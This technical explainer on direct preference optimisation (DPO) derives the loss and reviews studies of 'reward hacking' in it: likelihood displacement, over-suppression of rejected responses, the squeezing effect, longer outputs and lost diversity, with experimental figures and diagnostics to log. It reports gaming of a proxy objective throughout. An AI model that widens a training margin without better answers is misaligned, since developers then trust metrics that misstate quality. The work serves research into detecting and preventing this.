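# Reward hacking in direct preference optimisation: suppressed rejected responses, longer outputs and lost diversity

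## How direct preference optimisation works and what counts as hacking it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO replaces both the scoring model and the reinforcement learning with a loss function that can be written on one line.

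DPO's loss can fall without the model's answers getting any better. Researchers have found that models trained with DPO can write longer, less varied answers and get worse at things they could do before. Many papers call this reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where its meaning is fairly exact, but it is less exact in DPO because of how the loss is built.

### From example answers to preferences

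A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of every token in a response y to a prompt x gives π(y|x), the probability that the model would write exactly that response. This probability is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so people work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. Each nat lost makes a response about 2.7 times less probable, so losing five makes it about 148 times less probable.

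Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO. They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. SFT teaches only by imitation, so it can't mark an answer as bad or as slightly worse than another. Comparisons between answers provide that information. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks one. The chosen answer is the preferred response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l (for winner and loser). Developers often reuse public pairs that came from another model, in which case Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred responses to bring the starting model closer to the data.

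To get from choices to numbers, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the one with the higher reward has an 88 per cent chance. DPO depends on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged.

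In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices under this formula and then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the trained model, and it is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The setting β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could move towards odd responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

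### Deriving the loss

Take one prompt. The objective is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task is now to minimise the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Next, define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

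The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting sharper.

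Earlier work had already reached this formula. It is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to get Z(x). What Rafailov and colleagues did was to turn it round and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is still there and still out of reach. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same number in both, so it cancels. Put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π*, look for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, and the DPO loss for one pair follows:

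loss = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The log-ratio of a response is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the change in its log-probability, in nats, relative to the reference model. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, and it stands in for a reward model's score. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is −log σ(margin). The original DPO experiments used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A larger β should hold the model closer to the reference, because a given margin then requires a smaller difference between the two log-ratios. For example, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 nats at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5.

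*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO's KL penalty as implicit, present only through the reference model. In RLHF, the penalty is averaged over responses that the model generates during training, so drift from the reference model anywhere in its output is penalised. Standard DPO does not sample from the model during training. It scores two fixed responses per prompt, so the model's probabilities for all other responses can change without directly affecting the loss.

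### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response has a log-ratio of −5 nats and the rejected response −25. The implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5, so the margin is 2 and the loss is −log σ(2), about 0.13. At the start, when both log-ratios were zero, the loss was log 2, about 0.69. The loss has fallen even though the model is now about 148 times less likely than before to write the preferred response, and about 72 billion times less likely to write the rejected one.

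Since only the difference counts, very different outcomes can produce the same loss:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | +1.0 and −1.0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0 | −20 | 0 and −2.0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| −5 | −25 | −0.5 and −2.5 | 2 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the model has become more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, which is what most people imagine preference training does. The last row shows likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss also falls.

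Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report such a case in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap between them grew by 14.45. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell even further, by 27.55, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. When they changed the loss to push down less on rejected responses that were already improbable, the gap grew by only 8.48, but the preferred responses gained 1.17 and the unrelated ones lost only 1.42. A wide gap is therefore poor evidence that training has gone well. The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary use, since the model was tiny by current standards and the runs made five or six passes over the data, whereas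 larger DPO experiments often make one.

### Two senses of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the term "reward hacking" presupposes a true objective, which is what the developers want, and a proxy score, which they optimise because they cannot measure the true objective directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that score highly on the proxy while performance on the true objective gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

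In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, whose labels are expensive. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its "gold" scores, trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those pairs, and then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This divergence is reward hacking in the classical sense, and the experiment could show it because the proxy was a fixed model, separate from the one being trained.

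DPO has no such separate scorer. Its implicit reward is a function of the trained model's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the model does, and a rise in the margin is what the training objective is meant to produce. In 2023 the inventors of DPO asked whether a slight late decline in one of their dialogue experiments was over-optimisation, but left the question open. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, called reward hacking "not well-defined" for DPO and its relatives, but showed that something much like it happens anyway. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, tended to rise and then fall as the models moved away from the reference. The researchers found no training statistic that tracked this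 change. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one) was strongly related to the win rate, and among models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relationship with it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes the view that the implicit reward is a proxy like any other and that training exploits it. In its comparison on the same summarisation task, DPO with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters fell from a best win rate of 52.3 per cent to 49.2 by the end of training. A reinforcement-learning method with a learned reward model fell from a best of 55.8 per cent to 21.0. DPO's decline of about three points is small by comparison, and its final win rate is a single figure without an error range.

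From here on, reward hacking in DPO means widening the margin without improving the answers. Showing that it has happened requires measuring both. The training run provides the margin, but answer quality has to be measured outside the loss, by human judges, a judge model or a benchmark.

The worked pair is not yet a case of hacking under this definition, because we can't tell from the numbers whether the model's answers improved. The answers may well have improved. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first rose while the preferred responses were losing probability, and they argue that some loss is expected when the reference model has already had SFT on those responses. A longer answer is also not a hack if it is a better one. Two narrower terms are useful too. Over-optimisation is further training that improves the objective while real quality stalls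 or drops. Over-suppression is one possible mechanism, in which training lowers the probability of rejected responses beyond what improves the answers.

### From suppression to symptoms: a claim to test

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how over-suppression might do harm. It defines reward hacking in DPO as excessively lowering the probability of rejected responses to achieve a high implicit reward. This definition is tidy, but it makes the link between over-suppression and reward hacking true by definition, when that link should be tested empirically.

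They argue that because no probability can exceed 1, the model has limited room to raise the preferred response, so it widens the margin by pushing the rejected one down. But a rejected response is mostly ordinary language, with perhaps one fault, so suppressing all of it also suppresses its harmless features and limits what the model can express. In their account, this leads to long and repetitive output, a loss of diversity, and the forgetting of earlier knowledge. They also report a matching change inside the network, where the weight vectors of individual neurons point in more similar directions after DPO, and more so when β is small, whereas SFT spreads them out.

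There is some independent evidence that suppressing rejected responses can cause repetition. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without DPO's weighting of each pair. On summarisation, the model repeated the word "when" over and over, which they attributed to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. Unrestrained suppression can therefore wreck a model, but this result doesn't show whether the suppression in a normal DPO run is strong enough to cause the milder symptoms.

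Yang and colleagues offer mostly correlational evidence on whether suppressing rejected responses causes the other problems. In their DPO runs, the probability of rejected responses fell further than that of preferred ones, the neurons crowded together, and the answers grew longer. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the average length for Mistral 7B rose from 790 to 1,347. Their remedy, which restricts changes to the weights mainly to rotations, reduced both the suppression and the length. But it also changes much else about how the model can learn, so it does not isolate suppression as the cause.

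Their results also contain a hint that one symptom can ease while another gets worse. R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a penalty on length, gave slightly shorter answers than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both of the models in their main comparison. But in a test of forgetting on a third model, Llama-3-8B, its accuracy was 70.4 per cent, against 83.8 per cent for plain DPO. If all the symptoms had the same cause, a method that eased one would be unlikely to make another so much worse.

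Each symptom has at least one other possible cause. For longer outputs, the obvious candidate is the preference data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) points out that preference training picks up any feature that differs systematically between preferred and rejected responses, whether or not it reflects quality. If labellers tended to choose the longer answer, the model will learn to write longer answers. If this explanation is right, training on data where the preferred responses are shorter should make the model's answers shorter, whereas general damage from suppression gives no reason to expect that.

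A single token may cause the repetition. A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence marker, so if that marker becomes improbable, the text runs on. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, traces repetitive loops after DPO to a collapse in the marker's probability. Yamamoto and Kawahara had a similar problem with their own variant of the loss, and had to leave the marker out of the calculation to keep the model from repeating itself endlessly. This is still a kind of suppression, but it calls for a much more local repair than a general loss of expressive power would.

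Some loss of diversity follows from the objective itself. The optimum π* multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so with a small β it concentrates probability on the few responses with the highest reward. A model that reached this optimum exactly would lose diversity in this way even if it had suppressed nothing beyond what the objective requires.

The rejected responses may contain the knowledge that the model forgets. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, about two thirds of the rejected responses agreed with the correct answer on the facts, but plain DPO still made them less likely. The amount of forgetting may also be small. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then put it through SFT and DPO on general instructions. Its average accuracy on the questions fell by 1.2 points, from 85.0 per cent after the first stage to 83.8 per cent after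 the last, and some or all of that loss may have happened during the second round of SFT, before DPO began.

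## Why the loss pushes rejected responses down

DPO training usually lowers the probability of rejected responses more than it raises that of preferred responses, and it often lowers the probability of preferred responses too. No term in the loss requires this. Some of the proposed explanations account for less of it than their proponents think.

### Equal weight on both responses

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. Write m for the margin, and leave the prompt x out of the notation. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin is β times the difference between the two log-probabilities, plus a constant that depends only on the frozen reference model. The chain rule then gives the DPO gradient:

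∇loss = −βσ(−m) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

A step against this gradient raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l). The factor βσ(−m) multiplies both terms and sets the strength of the step. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability by one nat therefore reduces the loss by exactly as much as raising the preferred response's by one nat.

The factor βσ(−m) shrinks as the model separates the two responses. Its σ(−m) term is 0.5 at the start, when the margin m is zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. β also scales m, so a larger β makes the push stronger at the start but makes it fade much sooner as the gap between the log-ratios grows. At a gap of 20 nats, for example, β = 0.1 gives a margin of 2 and a factor of about 0.012, while β = 0.5 gives a margin of 10 and a factor of about 0.00002.

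Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived the same gradient token by token and found the same multiplier on both responses. The imbalance must therefore arise between the weights and the probabilities. At each position, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because of this division, changing one logit changes the probability of every token at that position, so training cannot adjust each response's log-probability separately.

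### Little room to rise

Yang and colleagues argue that over-suppression occurs because the preferred response's probability has little room to rise, so the rejected response's probability has to fall.

Take the position where the two responses first differ. Up to there they share the same text, so the model is choosing between the preferred token, the rejected token and all the others from a single set of logits. At such a position a DPO step raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. Make that amount 1. The gap between the two log-probabilities then always grows by 2 nats, but the split depends on where the probabilities started:

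| Start (preferred, rejected, others) | After the step | Preferred, nats | Rejected, nats | Share of gain from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.973, 0.007, 0.020 | +0.08 | −1.92 | 96% |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.814, 0.066, 0.120 | +0.49 | −1.51 | 76% |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.0027, 0.0004, 0.9969 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 50% |

In the first row, the preferred token already had a probability of 0.90, so its log-probability could rise by at most 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the increase in the gap therefore had to come from lowering the rejected token's probability. In the last row, both tokens start with probabilities far below 1, and each contributes half of the increase.

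The argument holds for tokens that already have a high probability, but not for whole responses, although people often state it that way. A hundred-token response has a tiny probability, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, SFT raised the average log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90 nats, leaving room for a further rise of 90 nats. With β = 0.1, a rise of only 50 nats would give a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01. In principle, DPO could reduce the loss almost entirely by making preferred responses more likely, without changing the probability of rejected ones.

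The ceiling matters more when more of the preferred tokens are near-certain. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports log-probabilities per token for Baichuan2-33B, a bilingual Chinese and English model. The model's own answers to mathematics problems averaged about −0.36 nats per token, a typical probability of 0.70, while reference solutions from the dataset averaged about −1.4, or roughly 0.24. The ceiling should therefore matter more when the preferred responses come from the model itself.

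The argument also can't explain likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability. The preferred token gained probability in every row of the table, and it would do so from any starting point, because its logit rises while no other logit does. A ceiling can make these gains small, but it can't turn them into losses.

### Dividing by a small probability

Yan and colleagues attribute this effect to the gradient of the loss. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities instead of the log-probabilities. Since the derivative of log π is 1/π, the gradient magnitudes are βσ(−m)/π(y_w) for the preferred response and βσ(−m)/π(y_l) for the rejected one. The ratio of the second to the first is π(y_w)/π(y_l). If the preferred response has probability 0.9 and the rejected one 0.05, the rejected response's derivative is 18 times as large. The ratio grows without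 limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

From this they derive three properties, the "3D" of their title. First, the probability of rejected responses drops drastically. Second, training degrades into only suppressing rejected responses, because the derivative for the preferred response vanishes while the derivative for the rejected one explodes. Third, the probability of the preferred response also falls, since it shares tokens and patterns with the rejected one, and the lost probability disperses over responses that appear nowhere in the data. Yan and colleagues credit Duanyu Feng and colleagues (2024) with a similar view of the gradients, but note that Feng's group did not test it on real language models.

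The algebra is right, but training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. Gradient descent changes the weights, the weights change the logits, and the softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Differentiating the softmax brings in a factor of π, which cancels the 1/π. When the two tokens are in different contexts, the push on each token's own logit is then proportional to one minus its probability. For tokens at 0.9 and 0.05, these factors are 0.1 and 0.95, a ratio of about 10. If the rejected token falls to one in a million, the ratio of probabilities rises to 900,000, but the ratio of the factors stays at about 10 because one minus a probability can't exceed 1. The part of the argument that still holds is the ceiling already described, where a token close to certainty barely responds to further pushing.

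Yan and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix, where they find that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale and that DPO "may not cause gradient numerical instability" when generating a single token. They maintain that the effect returns over a whole sequence, but do not derive it. The claim that the pull on preferred responses vanishes is true in the sense that σ(−m) goes to zero as the rejected response's probability falls, but the push on the rejected response contains the same factor and fades at the same rate.

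They also contrast DPO with training a separate reward model, where the derivatives for the two scores are equal and opposite. But by the same formula, DPO's derivatives with respect to its two implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. The methods differ because a reward model's scores can take any value, whereas a language model's probabilities have to sum to 1.

The experiments by Yan and colleagues are more useful than the theory. They first built a toy model, a small network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. Preferred and rejected responses all started at a probability of 0.12. The probabilities of the preferred responses rose at first, but much later they began to fall while those of the two unseen responses rose. These effects were worse when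 the rejected or preferred responses started at 0.02 instead, to imitate data from another model. However, the toy model was trained on the same few pairs for hundreds of epochs, and Yan and colleagues say they designed the training to amplify the effects.

They then trained two Baichuan2 models, of 13 and 33 billion parameters, for one epoch on 5,826 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The preferred answers came either from the 33-billion model or from the dataset's reference solutions. The rejected answers came either from the 33-billion model or from Qwen, a different and weaker model. The changes in average log-probability per token were as follows:

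| Preferred from | Rejected from | 13B, preferred | 13B, rejected | 33B, preferred | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Rejected responses moved further than preferred ones in seven of the eight runs, but the gradient ratio does not predict this asymmetry well. In the second row, the rejected responses were much more probable per token than the preferred ones. If the responses were of similar length, the ratio implies that the preferred ones should have moved further. They did in the larger model, but in the smaller one the rejected responses moved six times as far as the preferred ones.

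The third property hardly appears. Preferred responses lost probability in only two runs, both of which used the model family's own answers as the preferred and rejected responses. Of the four combinations, this one had the best or joint-best test results on nearly every measure. Yan and colleagues attribute its success to the slow decline of the rejected responses, but the results for their 13-billion-parameter model give a reason to doubt this. Among that model's other three runs, the one whose rejected responses fell furthest had the most fully correct answers on both mathematics tests, and the one whose rejected responses fell least had the fewest. The source of the responses seems to have mattered a good deal, but the amount of suppression did not track quality in any simple way.

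### Where the lost probability goes

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the log-probability of every response they tracked fell, including the preferred responses and rephrased versions of them. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the probability of some other responses must have risen.

Their explanation, which they call the squeezing effect, follows from how the softmax responds when training lowers a token's probability. At any one position, the negative half of the gradient lowers the log-probability of the rejected token. If the rejected token has probability p, this step changes its logit in proportion to −(1 − p) and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase, and exponentiation turns even modest differences between the increases into large shifts in probability.

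Here is a step of size 1 with four tokens, where the rejected token was already unlikely:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.893 |
| Second | 0.12 | +0.12 | 0.068 |
| Third | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.038 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token started with a probability of only 0.01 and lost about 0.008 of it, while the most likely token gained 0.093. The remaining 0.085 came from the second and third most likely tokens, which nobody had marked as bad. Their logits rose, but by so much less than the top token's that their probabilities nearly halved.

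Suppose instead that the rejected token has probability 0.80 and the three others have 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01. The same step lowers the rejected token to 0.748, and all three alternatives gain. Pushing down a likely token frees probability for the other tokens, while pushing down an unlikely one frees almost none and mostly moves probability from middling tokens to the most likely one.

Ren and Sutherland proved that in logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with a softmax on top, the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains it. They describe the other effects as trends. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs or when the rejected output already has little probability. Both conditions are common in DPO. Pretrained models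 assign most of their probability at each position to a few tokens, and public preference data usually contain responses by other models or people, which the model being trained would be unlikely to write. DPO also creates the second condition during training, because each step makes the rejected response less likely.

DPO's own weighting does not reliably prevent this. The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the model learns to separate a pair, but m measures only change relative to the reference model. A rejected response that was extremely unlikely before training still has a log-ratio of zero at the first step, so its pair receives a weight of 0.5, the same as every other pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs with "easy negatives", rejected responses that are easy to tell apart from the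 preferred ones, because DPO's weighting often damps their gradient too little. On this view, the problem comes from the unregulated push on the rejected response and is not inherent in learning from preferences.

#### Evidence from language models

To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models. Each training run used 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, another public collection. For 500 of the training prompts, they wrote or generated extra responses, such as paraphrases of both answers, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. They tracked the log-probability of each kind of response during training.

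As expected, preferred responses fell more slowly than their paraphrases, because only the originals received an upward push, and rejected responses fell faster than their paraphrases. To find where the lost probability went, the researchers built another sequence for each prompt by feeding the model the preferred response and, at every position, taking the token to which the model then gave the highest probability. Over eight epochs of DPO, the log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 nats, a gain of 50 nats, compared with the 40 nats by which SFT had raised the preferred responses.

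Each token in this sequence is chosen to follow the text of the preferred response, not the tokens chosen before it, so the sequence may not be grammatical. Because the researchers pick the top tokens afresh at each measurement, the sequence's log-probability is best read as a measure of how strongly the model concentrates probability on its top choices. By this measure, the model became much more sharply peaked. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, reports the same rise when random text replaced the preferred response as context, so the sharpening was not limited to text like the training data.

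In Mouiche and Bahi's run on Pythia-410M, only the most probable output gained probability, which fits the same pattern. They also altered the loss to push down less on rejected responses that were already improbable. This change directly tests the condition that Ren and Sutherland consider most harmful, and it largely stopped preferred and unrelated responses from losing probability.

Ren and Sutherland reasoned that if pushing down unlikely responses does the damage, making those responses more likely beforehand should help. So they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before standard DPO. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the probability of the most-likely-token sequence fell at the start of DPO instead of rising. ChatGPT preferred the altered model's answers to the standard model's in 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO, 65 per cent after two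 epochs and 69 per cent after four. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47, 52 and 60 per cent. Both judges' figures were somewhat lower after six epochs than after four.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result improved. But the altered model had also seen twice as many answers during SFT, and that wider training could have helped by itself, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Ren notes that both versions still produced degenerate replies after two epochs of DPO, though the altered one did so somewhat less. In one example from the thesis, the reply thanks the user again and again in nearly identical sentences. A sharply peaked model should be more prone to such loops, since writing a phrase once can make repeating it the most likely continuation. But neither work measured how much of the repetition the sharpening accounts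 for.

#### Why the two halves do not cancel

A serious objection to this argument is that the worked example used only the negative half of the gradient, while DPO always applies a positive half with the same strength. When both halves act on the same set of logits, the positive half exactly cancels the negative half's boosts to the other tokens. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and no other logit moves. The ceiling example used this update and showed no squeezing. Ren acknowledges the cancellation and that it conflicts with what happens in real DPO runs.

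The proposed explanation is that two responses share a context only until they first differ. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts from different text in each from the third word on, so the two halves of the loss act on different sets of logits. They can still affect each other through shared weights, but they no longer cancel neatly at these positions, and a long response has hundreds of them.

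Ren tested whether squeezing could build up in this way, using a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features. Every token in the preferred and rejected training sequences was drawn uniformly at random. Training on preferred sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter, which is correct because all 16 tokens were equally good. Adding rejected sequences of the same length, with equal and opposite strength, made the distributions distinctly more peaked. The data had no pattern to learn, so the peaks came from the updates. Ren explains that each positive push acts locally and the pushes land in different places, whereas negative pushes, wherever they land, keep raising the probability of the tokens that are already most likely.

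Ren and Sutherland also use this effect to explain why preferred responses become less likely. In a training set of N pairs, each preferred response gets one direct push upwards per epoch. Its own rejected partner pushes it down more when the model represents the two similarly. The other N − 1 rejected responses each squeeze it slightly, and over enough steps their combined effect can outweigh the direct push. Ren and Sutherland found that preferred responses fell more steeply after longer SFT, which is consistent with this explanation because longer SFT leaves a more peaked model.

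Yan and colleagues' Baichuan2 runs fit the squeezing explanation less well. Their rejected answers from Qwen were fairly unlikely under the models being trained, so squeezing should have been strongest there, yet the preferred answers became more likely. The length of training may explain the difference. Yan and colleagues made one pass over the data, while Ren and Sutherland made eight, and an effect that builds up from many small contributions would be weaker early on. If so, the curves from small models trained for many epochs exaggerate the effect in a typical one-epoch run.

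*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines why the effect can accelerate. It tracks the residual, which is the difference between the model's predicted distribution and the label. In ordinary training, the residual shrinks as the model fits the label, so the updates shrink too. Under a negative gradient, the residual grows, so each update makes the next one larger. The paper finds that this growth is fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. It uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" for the same phenomenon, but the terms are better kept separate, because squeezing moves probability to the model's most probable tokens and would raise the preferred response if it consisted of those tokens.

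### A loss that many models minimise

Squeezing describes what pushes probabilities down, but it doesn't explain why nothing in the loss counteracts the push. The reason is that the loss specifies very little, as Rafailov and colleagues explain using linear algebra in their 2024 work on over-optimisation.

A preference dataset can be written as a table Q, with a row for each training pair and a column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 under the preferred response, −1 under the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying Q by a vector of the model's log-ratios for all those combinations gives the difference between the two log-ratios for each pair. The DPO loss depends only on these differences, so any change to the log-ratios that Q maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. These changes form the null space of Q, which is vast because a preference dataset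 has perhaps a hundred thousand rows, while the number of columns grows exponentially with the length of the text.

The simplest change of this kind lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a model that assigns them 0.9 and 0.09 has the same loss as one that assigns them 0.0009 and 0.00009. The second model gives nearly all its probability to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are good or bad.

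Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses. The data contain two comparisons: one labeller preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The third response never appears in the data. DPO minimises its loss by giving the first two responses equal probability. It can do this with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, by putting all the probability on the third response, or with any mixture of the two.

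The contradiction in the labels matters to the example. Their formal result is that a loss with a minimum has infinitely many minima, some with weight on responses outside the data. The result requires a null-space change that involves the responses in the data, and conflicting labels are one way to get it. If the labels are consistent, the loss for a lone pair has no minimum and keeps shrinking towards zero as the margin grows. This is worse in one respect, because training never reaches a point where the push stops. The ceiling argument also applies here, because a preferred response's log-probability can rise only to zero, while a rejected response's can fall without limit. A margin that grew without end would therefore eventually have to come from suppression, though ordinary runs stop long before that.

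To see what happens without contradictory labels, the researchers used a small decision tree instead of a language model. The model picks one of three actions at each of three steps, so there are only 27 possible paths to track. They trained a recurrent neural network on three example paths, then applied DPO with a single comparison between two of them. They also tried two related losses, IPO and SLiC, and values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. The probability of the two compared paths fell, and a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the comparison.

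The probability gathered on a few of the outside paths rather than spreading evenly over the tree. Yan and colleagues predict that probability disperses randomly over unseen responses, whereas squeezing would concentrate it on responses the model already favoured. The tree result is closer to squeezing, as are Ren and Sutherland's measurements on language models. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tree experiment did not establish that the model favoured those paths beforehand.

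Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β might make the problem worse. One can read a DPO-trained model's logits as estimates of the reward still to come after each token. Each estimate then depends on the estimates for all possible next tokens, including those the data never cover. When β is small, each estimate is close to the maximum over those next tokens, so one unseen token with an inflated estimate can raise the estimates for all the tokens leading to it. The trends in their tree were much the same at every value of β, which gives this idea no particular support.

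The DPO results on the tree were also noisy. In one run at β = 0.1, the preferred path kept much of its probability. Three more runs with the same data and β divided the probability between the paths differently. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem is unconstrained, meaning that the data and the loss do not determine a single outcome.

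## Checking whether preferred responses fall too, and choosing pairs that prevent it

Many different models can reach the same DPO loss, so checking whether preferred responses have become less likely requires measuring their probabilities directly. The margin and preference accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) can't show this because, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, both responses may lose probability even when the ratio between them moves in the right direction.

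### What to log

The basic measurement is the average log-ratio, calculated separately for preferred and rejected responses. Training software often reports implicit rewards instead, and dividing them by β gives the log-ratios.

Calculating these averages on held-out pairs as well as training pairs is useful, because repeated passes over the data can raise the probability of the training responses through memorisation alone. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, compared Llama 3-8B before and after DPO on pairs it had not trained on. The average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell, and far fewer responses remained in the most probable range, a shift that a histogram shows better than an average.

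Mouiche and Bahi name three patterns to look for. In "absolute drift", the probabilities of both responses fall while the gap between them widens, which is visible in the separate log-ratios. In "squeezing", probability concentrates on the model's most confident outputs, so detecting it also requires tracking the log-probability of those outputs. In "valley collapse", the probabilities of already improbable responses fall disproportionately far, which can be detected by grouping the log-ratios by starting probability.

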